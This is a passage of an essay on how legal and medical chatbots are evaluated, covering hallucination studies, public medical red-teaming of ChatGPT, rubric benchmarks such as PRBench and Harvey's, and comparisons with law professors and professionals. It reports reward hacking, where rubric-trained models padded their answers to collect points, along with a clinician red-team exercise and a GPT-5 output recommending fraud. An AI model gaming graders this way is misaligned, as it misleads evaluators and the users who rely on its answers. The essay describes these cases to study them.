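| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without a document search, hallucinated about 43% of the time. The specialist tools hallucinated less often, but partly because they answered fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI could draw only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers, and it left most questions without a full answer. When it or the Westlaw tool answered directly, its answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

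Checking only that the cited case existed would have missed many of the errors. The Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court decided. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down.

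In some answers, the Westlaw tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was removing citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law while leaving the sentences that relied on them. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers was removing the citations they needed to check the rule.

The tools also failed for different reasons, and a single error could have several causes. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning, at 61%, often about relevant documents. A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

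Surprisingly, the tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises. When asked for a case in which careless government action had violated someone's right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that carelessness isn't enough. There were only 22 such questions, and for these alone the graders also accepted a refusal if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. Still, the result suggests that a type of question that reliably produced errors in one study may not do so in the next, so testers have to keep looking for new weak points.

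Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to find out whether document search had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising suggested. A hard test is fair for that purpose, since a few clear failures are enough to disprove a claim of perfection. It is much less suitable for predicting how often a law firm will receive a wrong answer, and the researchers did not present their percentages as the rate of hallucination in everyday legal research. The products have also changed since the test; LexisNexis released a new version soon afterward.

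Later tests used different products and tasks, so they don't directly measure improvement. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete realistic assignments with and without AI. Students using Vincent AI, a legal tool with document search, produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI, while those using OpenAI's general-purpose model o1-preview produced more. That is a much better result for document search, but the students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work. Later in 2025, the AI products in Vals AI's test of legal research outscored the lawyers in the control group.

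### Clinicians looking for errors in ChatGPT

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and developers often do it in private. Crystal Chang and colleagues organised a public version for medicine, described in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025). Eighty people took part, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. They wrote questions based on realistic clinical situations and looked for answers that were unsafe, inaccurate, biased or careless with private information. Six reviewers with medical training then rechecked the answers.

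The exercise produced 376 different prompts. The researchers gave each one to four versions of ChatGPT and judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.0% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o, which came out after the event.

The participants were trying to provoke bad answers, so the 20.1% does not show how often patients would have received one. The comparison between versions is more informative because all four answered the same prompts. Internet access did not help overall, and the newest model was no better than GPT-4. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, 21.5% got inappropriate answers from later versions. Some of that may be chance variation between replies, but a clinician who had tested GPT-3.5 on her own questions would still have needed to test the later versions.

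### Colombian law

Most of this evidence about law comes from the United States. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialist lawyers reviewed them. The models had no internet access, so the test measured what they had learned in training.

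On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1. AI judges produced this score by comparing each answer with an expert's, so an answer could lose points for leaving something out or for adding something the expert had not mentioned. The score is therefore not the percentage of answers that were correct. A separate AI judge rated only 8.8% of a sample of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while a legal expert and two students rated 41.8% useful. The models were clearly better at recognising a correct answer than at writing one, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the written answers are graded.

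The results for citations are easier to interpret. In a subset of 350 questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and only 1.6% did not exist. A program that checked only whether each source existed would have caught about one in thirty of the bad citations. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. An AI judge graded the citations as well, but when the human team checked them one by one, they agreed with the judge in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation.

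Colombia has a civil-law system, in which lawyers rely mainly on written codes and statutes, so they often need to know exactly which article applies. The models were weak at this. Of the ten hardest written questions, four asked for an article of the same 2022 law on conciliation, a way of settling disputes without a trial, and three asked which judge had written a certain ruling. The models were much better at explaining the difference between two legal concepts. An expert in Colombia could therefore expose many of the models by asking for something that sounds trivial, such as the number of an article, whereas the American tools more often misread what a court had decided.

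Part of this difference must come from the tests. The American products could search for documents, but the Colombian test didn't allow it, so nobody can tell from these studies how much harder Colombian law is for a chatbot. A fair comparison would need the same models, the same access to sources and matching questions from both countries.

The Colombian results also bear on the common shortcut of checking one chatbot's answer by asking another. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues also combined the answers of all 15 models by majority vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than using Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

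## How experts turn their judgement into scores

The lawyer who checks the chatbot's answer to the Leeds tenant produces a list of faults, some trivial and one so serious that the tenant could lose her home. That list is enough for the tenant, but a tester who wants to compare forty models on hundreds of questions also needs a score for each answer, and different graders should arrive at roughly the same score. To get such scores, testers usually use a rubric, which is an expert's weighted list of criteria for one task.

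*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational testing. A teacher can give an essay one overall grade, grade its argument and style separately, or tick which statements on a list are true of it. Recent tests of professional work mostly use checklists, because two graders are more likely to agree on whether a memo names the deadline than on whether it deserves seven out of ten.

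*HealthBench* (2025), by Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, uses this method to test medical answers. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, each with a point value. Scale AI's *PRBench* (November 2025) applies HealthBench's method, including its scoring formula, to law and finance.

### Writing the criteria

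*PRBench* contains 500 legal and 600 financial tasks written by 182 professionals. The legal experts all have a law degree, and the finance experts each have a master's degree, a professional qualification in investment analysis or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on questions they had asked chatbots or that clients had asked them. Almost half of the legal questions are the kind a non-lawyer would ask. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns, and the grader assesses only the chatbot's last reply.

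The task's author then writes 10 to 30 criteria for it. Each criterion must be plainly true or false of an answer, test only one thing and include all the information a grader needs. For example, "States that the claim must reach the court by 3 March" would meet these rules, but "Handles deadlines well" would not. Together, the criteria should cover everything in a perfect answer without counting anything twice.

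Every criterion gets a nonzero weight from −10 to +10. A weight of 8 to 10 means the answer fails without it, 4 to 7 means it makes the answer materially better, and 1 to 3 means it is an optional extra. Negative weights work the same way for things the answer should not contain, from irrelevant tangents to advice that could do serious harm.

A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules. Experts who had not written the task then marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9% of them. The figure is high, but these experts judged the criteria one at a time, and confirming that a criterion belongs in a rubric is easier than noticing that one is missing. If the disputed 6.1% were spread at random, a rubric with 17 criteria, the median for law, would have a 34% chance (0.939¹⁷) of having no disputed criteria.

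### From ticks to a score

A grader now marks each criterion true or false of the answer. *PRBench* uses an AI judge for this, OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other. The score for one task is

points earned, including deductions / sum of all positive weights

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on all tasks. A task score can be negative, which lowers the average. If the average is below zero, it counts as zero, so overall scores fall between 0 and 1.

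Suppose a client has lost her job and asks a chatbot whether she can sue. In an invented rubric, an answer earns 10 points for the correct filing deadline, 6 for naming the right court, 4 for explaining what she would have to prove and 3 for suggesting that she ask her employer for written reasons. It loses 9 points if it relies on a repealed statute. An answer can earn at most 23 points, and its score is its total divided by 23. An answer that misses only the deadline earns 13 points and scores 13/23, or 0.57. If it also relies on the repealed statute, it scores 4/23, or 0.17.

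*PRBench* also has a second formula, which it uses to compare categories of criteria. It places the answer between the lowest and highest possible totals for the task:

(points earned − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The lowest possible total here is −9 and the highest is 23, a range of 32 points. The two answers now score 22/32, or 0.69, and 13/32, or 0.41.

| Answer | Points | Main score | Rescaled score | Meets every requirement? |
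|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and free of errors | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Omits only the request for written reasons | 20 | 0.87 | 0.91 | No |
| Misses only the deadline | 13 | 0.57 | 0.69 | No |
| Gives the deadline and nothing else | 10 | 0.43 | 0.59 | No |
| Misses the deadline and relies on the repealed statute | 4 | 0.17 | 0.41 | No |
| Blank page | 0 | 0.00 | 0.28 | No |

The blank page scores 0.28 because rescaling amounts to awarding nine points for not relying on the repealed statute, and a blank page doesn't rely on anything. The advantage of the rescaled score is that, unlike the main score, it stays the same whether an author phrases a point as a penalty for an error or as a reward for avoiding it.

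Both formulas rank the answer that gives everything except the deadline above the one that gives only the deadline. A lawyer might well prefer the second, even though it is a poor answer, because the client would at least file on time. With the first, she could prepare a good claim and have the court refuse it because it was late.

Longer rubrics make this worse because the most important criterion counts for less of the score. The weight of a single criterion can't exceed 10, so if the positive weights add up to 100, an answer that misses only the deadline scores 0.90. *PRBench* defines an answer that lacks a critically important element as one that does not adequately address the question, but its formula has no rule for failing such an answer.

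### Partial credit or all or nothing

Harvey, the legal AI company, avoids this problem in its Legal Agent Benchmark by passing a model on a task only if its work meets every criterion. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, with more than 75,000 criteria. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe a task in which the model must search the files on a $458 million company purchase for contracts that a change of owner would affect, then write a memo for the board. The task's 57 criteria cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents. A report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", they argue, because either of the two it missed could change the price or surface after the deal has closed.

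All-or-nothing scoring makes a strong model look far weaker. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. On 19 November, the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.30% of the criteria but passed only 27.08% of the tasks. The public tasks average about 60 criteria. If the private ones are similar and the model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass only about 10% of tasks (0.963⁶⁰). Its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, as the errors in Google's coffee-mug test were. All-or-nothing scoring also widens small differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, less than two points behind Gemini, but passed 16.25% of the tasks.

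The share of criteria met and the pass rate are useful to different people. A partner reviewing a junior colleague's draft can use a memo that finds eight of ten risks if she would find the other two herself. For her, the share of criteria met is a fair guide to how much work remains. A client who acts on the memo without a lawyer has nobody to find the missing risks, so the pass rate is closer to what matters to the client.

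But the pass rate also counts every failure equally. In the invented example, the answer that omits the request for written reasons fails just like the one with the repealed statute. Harvey's criteria cover formatting choices as well as deadlines and dollar amounts, so a memo that gets all the law right could fail because of its layout.

All-or-nothing scoring also depends much more on the quality of the rubric. One mistaken criterion makes a task impossible to pass under Harvey's rule, whereas a good answer would lose only a few points under partial credit. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no answer could have met them. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Even with a correct rubric, a grader who wrongly rejects one criterion in a hundred would fail a perfect memo with 60 criteria about 45% of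 the time.

A compromise is to give partial credit unless the answer contains a dangerous error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores open medical answers by the share of available points they earn, but any safety-critical error reduces the score to zero. In the job-loss example, a rule like this would give zero to the answer that relies on the repealed statute if the expert had classed that error as critical. The answer that omits the deadline would still score 0.57 unless the expert had classed that omission as critical too. I think the rule is better than either extreme for advice that people act on directly, but it works only if the expert can say in advance which errors are critical.

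### What the models scored

When Scale AI published *PRBench* in November 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored highest of the 20 models, with 0.50 on the legal tasks and 0.51 on the financial ones. On the "hard" half of each set, it scored 0.37 in law and 0.39 in finance. The effect of web search varied by model. On the hard legal tasks, it raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26.

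A year later, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has the top legal score in Scale AI's public ranking, at 61.23 out of 100. GPT-5 Pro is still listed at 49.89, which matches its original score on all 500 legal tasks. The other scores in the ranking are therefore presumably for the full set too, and should not be compared with the 0.37.

Some much stronger models score lower than the leaders of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.08, almost six points below GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 48.97, nearly ten points below Fable 5.1, although Scale AI ran the newer model at a lower effort setting. Gemini 4 Argon, which leads on Harvey's tasks, is 22nd. OpenAI's models probably haven't become worse at law in a year. They may write shorter answers or leave out extras that the rubrics reward, or an AI judge from early 2025 may grade their answers wrongly. The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is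 a reason not to treat a *PRBench* score as a direct measure of legal ability.

The scores by category are more useful to a lawyer than the total. In the 2025 results, the leading models did best at following instructions. Scale AI names "handling uncertainty" and "supplemental insight" as clear weak points in both law and finance. Handling uncertainty means stating assumptions, asking about missing facts or explaining how different facts would change the result. Supplemental insight covers exceptions and defences that the user didn't ask about. Omissions like these are hard for a client to notice. Models also often reached a correct conclusion without showing enough reasoning for another professional to check it.

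Models with similar total scores could differ widely on narrower subjects. On a group of criteria about international and corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

Two other tests apply the same method to more professions. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each calling for a report of several pages. A task took 10 to 20 hours to prepare, and reviewers sent 41.4% of the criteria back for improvement. *Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks in seven fields, including law, medicine and education.

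| Test | Tasks | Who drafted the criteria | Best score at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | 1,100 | Experts | 0.50 in law, 0.51 in finance (GPT-5 Pro) |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | Experts, who could not use AI | 65.9% (GPT-5) |
| *Xpertbench* | 1,346 | AI models, with experts revising the drafts | 66.2% on 245 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The last column does not show that law is harder than physics. *Xpertbench* uses only positive weights, so an answer loses points for an error only if a criterion rewards avoiding it. Without such a criterion, the answer with the missed deadline and the repealed statute would score 0.57 under *Xpertbench*'s formula, compared with 0.17 under *PRBench*'s.

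Letting a model draft the criteria saves expensive expert time, but the criteria may favour answers like the model's own. Wang and colleagues cite DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the criteria and the reference answers and then scored over 97% of the available marks. The experts' revisions seem to have prevented this in *Xpertbench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped draft its rubrics and also served as the judge, yet it came last of the 14 models, with 38.2%. An expert who starts from a model's list may still miss points that models tend to overlook.

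### Choosing tasks that models fail

Scale AI ranked all the tasks by the average score of the models it had tested and took the lowest-scoring half as the hard tasks. Low scores on this half are therefore partly a result of how it was selected. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.50 on all the legal tasks and 0.37 on the hard half, which means it scored about 0.63 on the other half.

Selecting tasks this way also favours bad rubrics. If a rubric's author has made a mistake about the law or insists on an eccentric point, every model will score badly on the task, and it will end up in the hard half. Reviewers rejected 6.1% of criteria, and the rejected ones may be more common in that half. Nobody has published that breakdown, though Scale AI has the data to do so.

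The other two tests select for difficulty earlier. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks that would be hard for the best models of July 2025, and ByteDance's staff kept the prompts that challenged current models. This is reasonable, because a test that every model passes cannot show progress. But the scores, like those on the lawyer's trick questions about the tenancy, are a poor guide to how models perform in ordinary use.

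### Longer answers

Most criteria reward an answer for containing something. A chatbot that adds three more topics may gain points for one and will lose nothing for the other two, unless the rubric penalises them. Developers who train models on rubrics therefore have a reason to make them wordy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during such training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 with *HealthBench*'s rubrics. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but did no better on those that require something to be absent, and each extra claim added a risk of error.

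Training a model on rubrics can shorten its answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a model's medical answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on human-written rubrics, and 364 after training on the researchers' own reusable set of criteria.

Padding alone doesn't seem to earn points either. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because they covered more of the criteria. But two models had almost identical average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's. *PRBench*'s first results fit this explanation, since the models with the longest answers wrote nearly twice as much as the top scorers.

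Some testers now correct for length. *HealthBench Professional*, a later OpenAI test, deducts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on it. An answer of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09. *MDIA* reports that the system's answers of under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out things the rubrics required. Answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. A penalty of that size discourages rambling without making it worthwhile to omit a drug dose or, in law, a deadline.

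### Good answers that the author did not foresee

A criterion has to be specific to be objective, but a specific criterion can exclude a good answer. One of *PRBench*'s finance tasks is to explain how a bank can keep enough cash on hand during a market shock. A criterion worth seven points requires at least two payment tactics from a list of six. An answer that included a better tactic not on the list would get no credit for it. But as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out, a looser criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves the grader to decide what counts as overstating.

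A reply can also lose points for asking a question. If the client who lost her job hasn't said when it happened, the best reply may be to ask for the date before giving any advice. But a grader who sees only that reply would have to mark the deadline, the court and the elements of the claim as missing.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a lawyer's judgement a rubric captures. They took 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark and told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers scored each answer with the expert-written rubric on some tasks, and chose the better of two answers on others.

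When the lawyers chose directly between two answers, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores put the higher-level answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Scoring an answer with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a choice. The two answers got the same mark in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, so most of the criteria did not separate the levels.

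One explanation is that lawyers recognise qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgement but find them hard to list in advance. Another is that they were choosing the longer answer. The higher-level answers were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons with the length difference reversed. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that part would leave the lawyers at roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a memo that deals with more exceptions has to be longer, and nobody adjusted the rubric scores in the same way.

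The experiment also assumes that Claude's "excellent" answers were better. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those between junior colleagues' drafts, but they were subtle. If answers at all three levels covered the same essential points and differed mainly in polish, similar rubric scores would be correct. The result is therefore good evidence that rubrics miss subtle differences, but weak evidence that they miss serious ones, such as a wrong deadline. Rubrics also let a developer or client look up exactly what was missing, which a choice between two answers does not.

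### Tests from companies that sell expert data

Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes Scale AI as a data-labelling company. Such companies pay people to write and grade the material developers use to train models, so Scale AI stands to gain if developers conclude that their models need more help from experts. Scale AI concluded from *PRBench* that general-purpose models were not yet appropriate for critical decisions, and it offered the test to developers as a guide to improvement. ByteDance has a similar interest, since *Xpertbench* recruited its experts through a ByteDance service that supplies expert-written data for training and testing. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, and a test that shows how far a model alone falls short may help Harvey sell those tools.

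Scale AI also has an apparent conflict of interest, because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and Meta's models now hold three of the top four places in the legal ranking. Favouritism is not needed to explain their lead, though, since Meta's models also took four of the top five places when Vals AI ran Harvey's private tasks.

A company with a commercial interest can still write a sound rubric, and Scale AI has done more than most companies to let others check its work. It published all 1,100 tasks with their criteria, so a lawyer who doubts a score can read the rubric behind it. But developers can also train on the published tasks, so Scale AI keeps a separate private set to watch for this. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) both base their legal rankings on tasks that Harvey has not released. Outsiders can't inspect those tasks, so they have to trust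 Harvey that the remaining criteria are sound.

*PRBench* reports results only for models, so it also lacks the human comparison needed to conclude that models are unready. An experienced lawyer answering the same questions without seeing the rubrics might score 0.9, or she might score 0.6 because she left out optional extras and solved some problems in ways the rubric's author had not listed. Until lawyers take the test, we can't tell from a model's score of 0.50 or 0.61 whether a client would have been better off asking a lawyer.

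## When experts compare chatbots with their colleagues

In several recent tests, chatbots and professionals did the same tasks, and the chatbots did very well when other experts graded the results blind. These tests are the best evidence against the view that experts notice the flaws in a chatbot's answers.

### Sixteen contracts professors

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) invited all sixty professors who had recently taught contract law from one American casebook. Sixteen took part, from fourteen law schools. Each wrote eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose forty of these. Ten concerned a particular case or statute, ten a legal concept, ten the reasons behind a rule, and ten an invented situation. In one of the invented situations, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming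 race to Alcatraz Island, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there, and the question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google products answered all forty questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, and NotebookLM, which ran largely on the same model but could also search the casebook. The researchers told both to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers. The professors then saw pairs of unlabelled answers, never including their own, and chose from each pair the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 choices in all.

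The models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. Each of the sixteen professors chose the AI answers at least 56% of the time. Only one professor's answers won more than half of their comparisons with the models (51%), and the lowest-scoring professor's won 3%. Gemini did nearly as well on questions about invented situations (74%), which require applying the law, as on questions about cases and statutes (77%). The researchers also used an AI judge to add newer models to the comparison, and all the newer models ranked above the average professor.

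The professors could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of judges flagged each AI answer and 12.06% flagged each answer by a colleague. The 3.53% could mean that most judges objected to a few answers or that a few judges objected to many. One professor had a rate of almost 40%, but without that person the professors' average would still be about 10%.

Salinas and colleagues found that the stronger professors, those whose own answers won more often, were no more critical of the AI than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that better lawyers notice flaws that others don't, but with only sixteen professors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

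The researchers also tested whether the AI answers won because of their style, measuring features such as length, structure, legal references, confident tone and readability. Longer answers won more often, and more readable ones won less often. The models still won more often than these features predicted. But counts of words and punctuation cannot capture a well-chosen example or a graceful explanation, so style may explain more of the advantage than the analysis suggests.

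Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more than the models' win rate required. The paper sets a low bar for this. If every professor had picked Gemini at random 76% of the time, two of them would have agreed in

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

or 64% of cases. The professors actually agreed about 65% of the time on legal concepts and invented situations, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on the reasons behind rules. The evidence for a shared standard is good for the last group and thin for the others.

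### What a forced choice measures

A forced choice shows which of two answers an expert would rather use. It is a sensible measure when good lawyers can defend opposite conclusions and nobody can write an answer key. But a 75% win rate doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. The professors couldn't declare a tie, so a small advantage that most of them noticed would produce the same win rate as a large one.

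The experts also have to pick a winner when both answers are wrong. Under the modern American rule, the man with the bullhorn cannot withdraw his offer once the swimmers have started, though an older rule let him do so until someone finished. If the professor and the model had both given the older rule, one of them would still have won. The harm flags partly cover this case, but they were optional.

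In a trial run, each choice took about 45 seconds. A professor who teaches the same cases every year can spot a misstatement of contract law in that time, but she can't look up a source.

The professors who wrote the human answers also had little time. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer, to avoid research, and to imagine a queue of students and a faculty meeting about to start. Those conditions are realistic for office hours, the setting the study examined, but we learn much less from these answers about what the same professors would write for a client paying for an afternoon's work. A client's question also involves missing facts and documents to read, and a 90-word answer would rarely be enough.

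Salinas and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They measured the quality of answers, not whether students learned more from them, and they accept that the AI answers may have been merely good enough. Their volunteers came disproportionately from the top law schools. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that he isn't advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors, but that "blanket skepticism may be equally unwarranted".

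They also respond to researchers who found high error rates in legal chatbots, noting that many of those studies had no human comparison and tested older models that did not reason at length before answering. The first point is strong. When Magesh and colleagues found that one research tool gave false or falsely sourced answers to a third of their questions, nobody knew how a lawyer would have done on the same questions.

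### Lawyers with time to do research

The lawyers in Vals AI's October 2025 study of legal research worked under much better conditions than the professors. They came from a single American law firm and had experience doing research for clients. They had two weeks to answer about 200 questions and could use any tool that did not use generative AI. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing where it came from, giving half the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

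The lawyers averaged 69%, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and ChatGPT 80%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. ChatGPT was as accurate as the three specialist legal products but scored six points lower for its sources.

The lawyers lost many marks for being brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The lawyers gave the definition in the statute and one ruling, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% or more. The gap seems fair, since a trade association would probably need to know about those exceptions. But the lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, so their answers were more often incomplete than entirely wrong.

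Some of the figures are hard to interpret. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. Those margins would imply an overall gap of at least 21 points, but the published averages are only 5 to 9 points apart. Vals AI may have calculated the margins using the best AI answer to each question. It also reports that scores dropped by 14 points on questions about several jurisdictions, while press coverage gave the drop as 11 points. There were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's scores did not drop on them.

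The AI companies, unlike the lawyers, could withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never joined the study. The legal research company vLex joined and then pulled out, saying the test was not designed for tools like its own. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If companies with weak results are more likely to withdraw, the remaining scores make legal AI look better than it is. At least one of the participating companies is also a customer of Vals AI.

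### A day's work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 44 occupations and much longer tasks. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their real work, and published results for 220 of these. A typical task took a professional about seven hours and produced something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's, spending over an hour on each comparison.

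Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Since this figure counts ties as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 76% of its comparisons with law professors, scored no higher than 47.6% here. The tasks were very different, and the professionals here had hours to work instead of three minutes.

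The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layouts may have swayed the graders, since the models did well on slides and spreadsheets but were far behind people on plain text.

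Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals, and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. For the next release, in July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, in which Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks but compares models with each other. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866, nine points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which means it would win about 51% of their comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company sets the scale by fixing another model's rating at 1,600, so a rating shows how a model compares with other models and no longer with a professional.

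The tasks also come with full instructions, which real work often lacks. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

A model can lose a comparison by a little or by a lot, so the researchers asked additional experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. They rated about 29% of it unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of all its work was catastrophic by this measure. The true share may be higher, because the experts did not rate the work that won. They also didn't rate the professionals' work this way, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 or the professionals made more catastrophic mistakes.

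Checking for such mistakes uses up much of the time a model saves. An average task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 itself needed about 4.5 minutes. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work and starts again whenever it is worse than a colleague's, she spends on average

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This makes her only 1.12 times as fast as she would be without GPT-5, although the model alone is 90 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's success rate and the same review time, she would be about 2.3 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these estimates leave out the harm from any catastrophic mistake she misses.

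### Which human to compare with

The lawyers who test chatbots most critically are often leading specialists. *Of Monsters, Men, and Lawyers*, a March 2026 blog post by a lawyer with more than fifteen years' experience, argues against using such specialists as the standard. The blogger predicts that anyone who insists a chatbot must match an expert in the 99th percentile will be surprised when average practitioners love it and very good ones reluctantly start using it. Most clients don't have a lawyer that good, so a chatbot that falls short of the 99th percentile could still be better than the help they get now.

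The blogger also objects to testing a chatbot without detailed instructions. The post compares a general-purpose model to an English student who has read a lot of crime novels and knows the vocabulary of law without quite knowing what it means, but is easy to teach. The professors' choices do not fit this description well, because Gemini beat most of the professors with a six-sentence prompt and did slightly better than NotebookLM, which had the casebook. But thousands of textbooks and lecture notes explain first-year contract law, and the blogger is mainly concerned with knowledge that practitioners have never written down.

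For the many tenants who can't afford a lawyer, the right comparison is between a chatbot and a web search, a friend or no help at all. This is the lowest standard, but a chatbot doesn't automatically meet it. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot were no better at deciding what to do than people who used their usual sources.

The best argument for a stricter standard is the cost of mistakes. Suppose a chatbot explains things more clearly than a housing adviser, which is worth £50 to each tenant, but in 3 cases out of 100 it misses a deadline, which costs the tenant £5,000. The adviser never misses one. The chatbot would win 97 of 100 comparisons, but its users would gain 97 × £50 = £4,850 and lose 3 × £5,000 = £15,000, leaving them £10,150 worse off in total than the adviser's clients.

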